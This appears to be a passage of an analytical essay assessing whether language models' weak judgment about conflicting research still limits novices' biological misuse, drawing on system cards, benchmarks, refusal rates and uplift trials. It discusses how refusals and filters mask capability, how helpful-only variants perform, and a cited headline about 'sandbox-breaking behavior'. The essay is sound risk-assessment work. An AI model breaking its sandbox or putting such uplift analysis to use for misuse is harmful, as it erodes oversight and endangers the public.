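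The gap between specialists and other biologists was smaller in a separate exercise. Five biologists with doctoral-level training, two of them specialists in plant disease, each worked with an expert in language models for 16 hours on a plan to protect a crop from an imaginary disease. The plant disease specialists' teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from the others, and the best of the other teams beat one of the specialists' teams on every measure. The specialists' main advantage was in noticing small technical problems, including a trade-off that the model had not flagged.

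This is the best evidence in the card that a model can make up for missing expertise. But five teams is a very small sample, and everyone the graders called a generalist was a trained microbiologist. The teams also produced plans without carrying them out, so any error that would only show up in the laboratory went undetected.

Later models have shown much the same strengths and weaknesses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports no improvement on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the higher threshold. In November, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5.2 was highly capable of supporting literature review but showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). For example, the model cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overestimated how new a minor variation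 was.

These remarks fit the pattern in the benchmarks, where models find information more reliably than they weigh it, but they are opinions from small panels that the developer chose. Of the three chemistry experts who rated Mythos 5.1, two considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the third scored it zero. The reviewers also judged whole plans, and nobody recorded how often the model followed the weaker of two conflicting studies, so the remarks cannot be converted into an error rate for that task.

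### Refusals and other reasons for low scores

A model may refuse biology questions that it could answer correctly. In a June 2026 rerun of Laurent and colleagues' benchmark LABBench2, GPT-5.2 correctly answered 4 of 14 questions (29%) about planning DNA cloning, a routine laboratory technique. It refused about 40% of the questions (five or six) on biosecurity grounds, so it correctly answered roughly half of those it attempted. The 29% score describes how useful the model is to an ordinary biologist, while the score on attempted questions is a better guide to what it could do if someone got around its refusals. Both figures are imprecise because there were so few questions.

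The model that grades the answers can also refuse. In the same rerun, it declined to grade nine of the 168 LitQA3 answers. The published score of 79.9% excludes these. If all nine had counted as wrong, the score would have been about 76%.

Refusals do not explain every low score. None of the models in Meta's assessment refused any LitQA2 questions, and the highest refusal rate on any of its biology tests was about 4%. Most tests of how models weigh evidence use clinical questions or ordinary laboratory results, which are unlikely to trigger refusals.

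Safeguards outside the model can also distort results. Anthropic sells the same underlying model as Fable, which has stricter safeguards, and as Mythos, which organizations must apply to use. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to an older model, Claude Opus 5. A researcher who tested Fable on such tasks would therefore be measuring Opus 5 much of the time.

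The size of this effect changes as Anthropic adjusts its filters. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic reports that an August update cut the number of biology queries passed to a weaker model by about 85%. Two biology scores measured a month apart on the same product could differ for that reason alone.

To avoid the problem, Anthropic sometimes tests a "helpful-only" version of Mythos, which has no training to refuse harmful requests. But Anthropic says the overconfidence and other weaknesses its red teamers saw may be more pronounced in this version. Removing refusals may therefore make a model look more knowledgeable but less sensible than the one the public uses.

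### Trials with novices

Researchers run uplift trials to measure how much a model helps people, which the model's score cannot show. These trials compare people who have access to AI with people who do not. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical biology laboratory.

The team recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests. Everyone worked alone, in up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants were given goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed. The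 main measure was how many people completed three core tasks modeled on the production of a virus, using a harmless stand-in.

| Share completing all three core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Average forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four of the 77 people with AI and five of the 76 with only the internet finished all three tasks. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.759), but nine successes are too few to rule out a sizable effect. The 95% confidence interval puts the success rate with AI between about a quarter of the internet-only rate and 2.6 times that rate. Even if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

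Other results from the trial favor the group with AI. On the simplest of the core tasks, growing cells, 69% of that group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group (p = 0.059). Hong and colleagues also broke the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and 21 of these were completed by more people with AI than without. They then pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The team devised this last analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result, but a modest benefit seems more likely than none.

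One task in the trial also gave some evidence about novices' judgment. Participants had to choose DNA fragments and other materials, and the models often recommended the wrong ones. People with AI submitted their first requests sooner than the others but asked for the correct materials at about the same rate. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognize a wrong answer or ask a good follow-up question. This agrees with what Anthropic's reviewers noticed about users who carry errors forward. Laboratory skills were another obstacle. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, probably because some of these skills are easier to learn by watching.

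The participants had access to OpenAI's o3, which had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post by one of the trial's researchers for the evaluation group METR (2026). The gap between that score and the trial's result is a good reason not to treat benchmark scores as estimates of what a novice could achieve.

The benefit is much larger for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) describes a trial on eight sets of biosecurity-related problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also did better than experts with only the internet on three of the four sets that experts had attempted.

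The models often did better alone than the novices using them. Zhang takes this to mean that the users were not getting the models' best performance. It could also mean that users sometimes rejected correct answers, which would be a failure of human judgment. Either way, a more skilled user or a more autonomous agent might achieve more than the trial's novices did.

Good answers to separate problems do not guarantee a workable plan. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the system card for an Anthropic model from April 2026, lists an uplift trial on written virology protocols with an average of 4.3 critical failures. A later exercise with Mythos 5.2 suggests that models now save people more time. In the results that Mowshowitz quotes, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than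 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters to suppose that a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold laboratory uplift. The forecasters associated that result with a twofold rise in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. It is reasonable to expect the risk to rise by less than the laboratory effect, because an attack has other barriers. The estimate is still informed guesswork, and the forecasts of the original trial's results were well off.

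### From finding a paper to making it work

A literature agent can give a novice a specialist's judgment on a disputed point only if the agent or the novice finds the relevant papers, notices that they conflict, decides whether the studies are comparable, and chooses the better-supported finding. The novice must then use that finding successfully in a laboratory. Researchers have measured something close to each of these steps, but never all of them together.

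| Step | Closest measurement | Result | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the paper | LitQA3 | 85% of questions answered correctly | General biology |
| Notice the conflict | ContraDetect | About 53% of false statements flagged | General biology |
| Decide whether the studies are comparable | DrugCon | F1 of 0.482 for naming reasons | Drug trials |
| Choose the better-supported finding | MedEvidence | 62% agreement with expert reviewers | Medical treatments |
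| Make it work in a laboratory | Hong and colleagues' trial | 5.2% success with AI, 6.6% without | Harmless stand-in |

The evidence is strongest for the first step. The ContraDetect and MedEvidence results come from models well behind current ones. For the third step, naming why two trials disagree is only part of deciding whether they are comparable. The trial measured the fifth step directly, but with models from mid-2025.

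Multiplying these results to get an overall chance of success would be a mistake, because they use different scales and the steps depend on one another. For example, an agent that finds ten papers on a question has a better chance of noticing a conflict than one that finds two. People can also skip steps. A user may happen to read the sounder paper without ever noticing a conflict, or may notice the conflict, test both findings in the laboratory and keep whichever works.

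All five measurements come from harmless subjects. Performance on dangerous subjects could be worse, because models refuse more often, fewer people work on them, and some results are never openly published. It could also be better if a few careful laboratories produced most of the papers. Some developers do test sensitive subjects. Meta's assessment, for example, includes private questions on laboratory knowledge and protocols, but none of its published categories covers choosing between conflicting papers. The gap in LABBench2 is broader, since Laurent and colleagues say it leaves out laboratory work, unclear goals, and projects that take days or weeks of repeated attempts. Misplaced trust in a paper does the most damage under those conditions.

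### The case that poor judgment still limits misuse

Small error rates add up when a project depends on several disputed findings. Suppose it depends on four, each with two possible answers, and that a mistake on any of them is enough to make the project fail. Someone who guesses will get all four right about 6% of the time. An agent that is right 78% of the time, which is the best score on ProClaim-eval's biology claims, will get all four right about 37% of the time if its errors are independent:

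0.78⁴ = 0.37

The agent would still fail more often than not. The 78% is probably generous, too, because most ProClaim-eval claims are settled.

A novice may also be unable to recover from the mistake. An experiment can fail because of a bad paper, a bad batch of materials or poor technique. A specialist can often narrow down the cause, but a novice has to rely on the same model that recommended the paper, and the red teamers found that model overly reassuring until challenged. Hong and colleagues' participants had unlimited attempts, a fully equipped laboratory and objective checks on their work, yet about 95% of those with AI didn't finish the core tasks. Someone working in secret would probably have none of these advantages.

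Those who doubt this limit can point out that the same calculation shows the agent raising the chance of success sixfold, from 6% to 37%. A person who can try again does not need to be right the first time. Many projects may also involve few disputed findings, since the experts' verdicts on ContraCrow's flags imply fewer than two contradicted claims per paper. (An uncontradicted claim can still be wrong, because nobody may have checked it.)

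The more serious objection is that the model's user may already have good judgment. A trained biologist who moves into an unfamiliar field needs help finding and reading papers, which is what models do best, and can challenge a doubtful answer. The crop-disease exercise suggests that such people can come close to a specialist's level. A trial of novices provides almost no evidence about them. Defenders of the limit can reply that there are far fewer trained biologists than untrained people, and that many trained biologists could already judge the literature without AI. That is reasonable, but it means the limit applies mainly to novices.

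### The case that the limit is unreliable

Most of the low scores for judgment come from old models, and models have since improved so quickly that a weakness measured in 2024 or 2025 may no longer exist. Finding papers also used to be a serious obstacle, but agents now answer most LitQA3 questions correctly.

Some apparent failures of judgment also disappear after a small change. For example, adding one sentence more than doubled Claude Opus 5's success on the laboratory-record puzzles. A model's failure on one test offers little protection if a developer, a better agent or a persistent user can bring out an ability the model already has.

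The change may also come without warning. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 belongs below Anthropic's higher threshold but doubts that the current method, in which small panels rate each new model as slightly better than the last, would detect a sudden jump in advance. Poor judgment also differs from a deliberate safeguard, such as a filter that a developer can tighten, because no one controls it. Once a model with good judgment is available to download, its developer cannot take that judgment away.

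Judgment has so far improved more slowly than other abilities. In its descriptions of Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, Anthropic praises or assumes strong technical skills but reports weak judgment in all three. The training that Igoe and colleagues tried also did almost nothing to help a model recognize good evidence in unfamiliar fields. The puzzle result is limited too, because the helpful sentence came from researchers who knew what the model was likely to overlook, and a novice would not know what to add.

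These replies give good reason to doubt that the limit has already disappeared, but weaker reason to expect it to last, because the three Anthropic models all came out within a few months of one another in 2026, and one training experiment cannot show what larger efforts will achieve. On present evidence, poor judgment probably still holds back novices, though nobody has measured by how much, and it would be unwise to plan on this continuing. Anthropic's policy is consistent with this view, since the company restricted access to Mythos 5.1's more sensitive biology abilities even though it had concluded that the model's judgment was too poor to replace a scarce expert.

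A harmless experiment could narrow the disagreement. Researchers could choose an ordinary laboratory goal for which two published methods conflict and specialists already know which one works. They could give novices and trained biologists either a current literature agent or only a search engine, and record which method each person chose, why, and whether it worked. Unlike the existing trials, this experiment would distinguish people who trusted the wrong paper from those who chose the right one but could not carry out its method.
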